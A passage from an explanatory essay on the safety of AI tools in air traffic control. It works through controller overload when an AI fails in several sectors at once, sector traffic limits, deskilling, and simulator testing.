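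Stopping is a safe fallback for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block an ambulance. Air traffic control could have the same problem with worse consequences. The Mallard agent, for example, leaves storms to human controllers. If it ran in ten neighbouring sectors, one line of thunderstorms could force all ten controllers to take over full sectors within a few minutes, and the supervisor would have no spare staff to help them.

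### How much traffic can people handle by hand?

One reason to buy an AI is to fit in more traffic. Bedford told Congress that flying from Atlanta to New York takes almost 40 minutes longer than it did 20 years ago because "the 'road' is clogged", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). But if a controller is handling more aircraft than they could manage without the AI, they will have too many when it fails.

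Suppose a controller can safely handle 12 aircraft by hand and 18 with an AI. Each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross her sector, and they are evenly spread out. The AI fails when she has 18. Controllers in neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop sending her more. Her total then falls by 1.2 aircraft a minute, so she is back to 12 after another five minutes, having been overloaded for ten minutes in all.

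A controller whose AI fails relies on neighbouring sectors to hold traffic back. If they use the same AI and it has failed for them too, their controllers are just as overloaded as she is. A ground stop doesn't help quickly, because flights that took off an hour ago are still on their way. A traffic limit that is safe when one sector loses its AI could therefore be very dangerous when all of them do.

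The simplest answer is to allow no more than 12 aircraft. The AI could still save fuel and make the controller's work easier, but it would add no capacity, and airlines would have some reason to object. The United States handles about 45,000 flights a day. If AI made room for 5% more, the extra 2,250 flights a day would make up for 12,462 cancellations in less than six days. Counting flights alone, the added capacity would justify accepting a ground stop every year.

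So the argument for a limit rests on safety during the overloaded minutes, not on the cancellations afterwards. This suggests that the right limit could be somewhat higher than 12. It should depend on whether controllers can reduce traffic from the usual amount to the amount they can manage by hand without losing separation. A second controller who can take over half the sector within two minutes would justify a higher limit, as would empty altitudes to move aircraft into.

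A control room can measure this in a simulator by switching off the AI without warning, at the busiest moment and in several sectors at once. It should repeat the test every year or so, because the result will change. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without their AI had worked with it for only a few months. If controllers rarely practise and their manual limit falls from 12 to 10, the overload in the example lasts almost 12 minutes instead of ten, with the same AI and traffic. Controllers who trained with the AI from the start may never have been able to handle 12.

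For now, SMART raises this problem only indirectly. It moves flights between sectors whose limits assume that controllers separate the traffic themselves, so if it failed, each controller should still have a manageable number of aircraft. That would change if its forecasts proved so good that the FAA raised the limits or stopped leaving a margin for surprises. Controllers would then depend on a planning tool that never gives them instructions, and they might not realize how much they depended on it until it failed.
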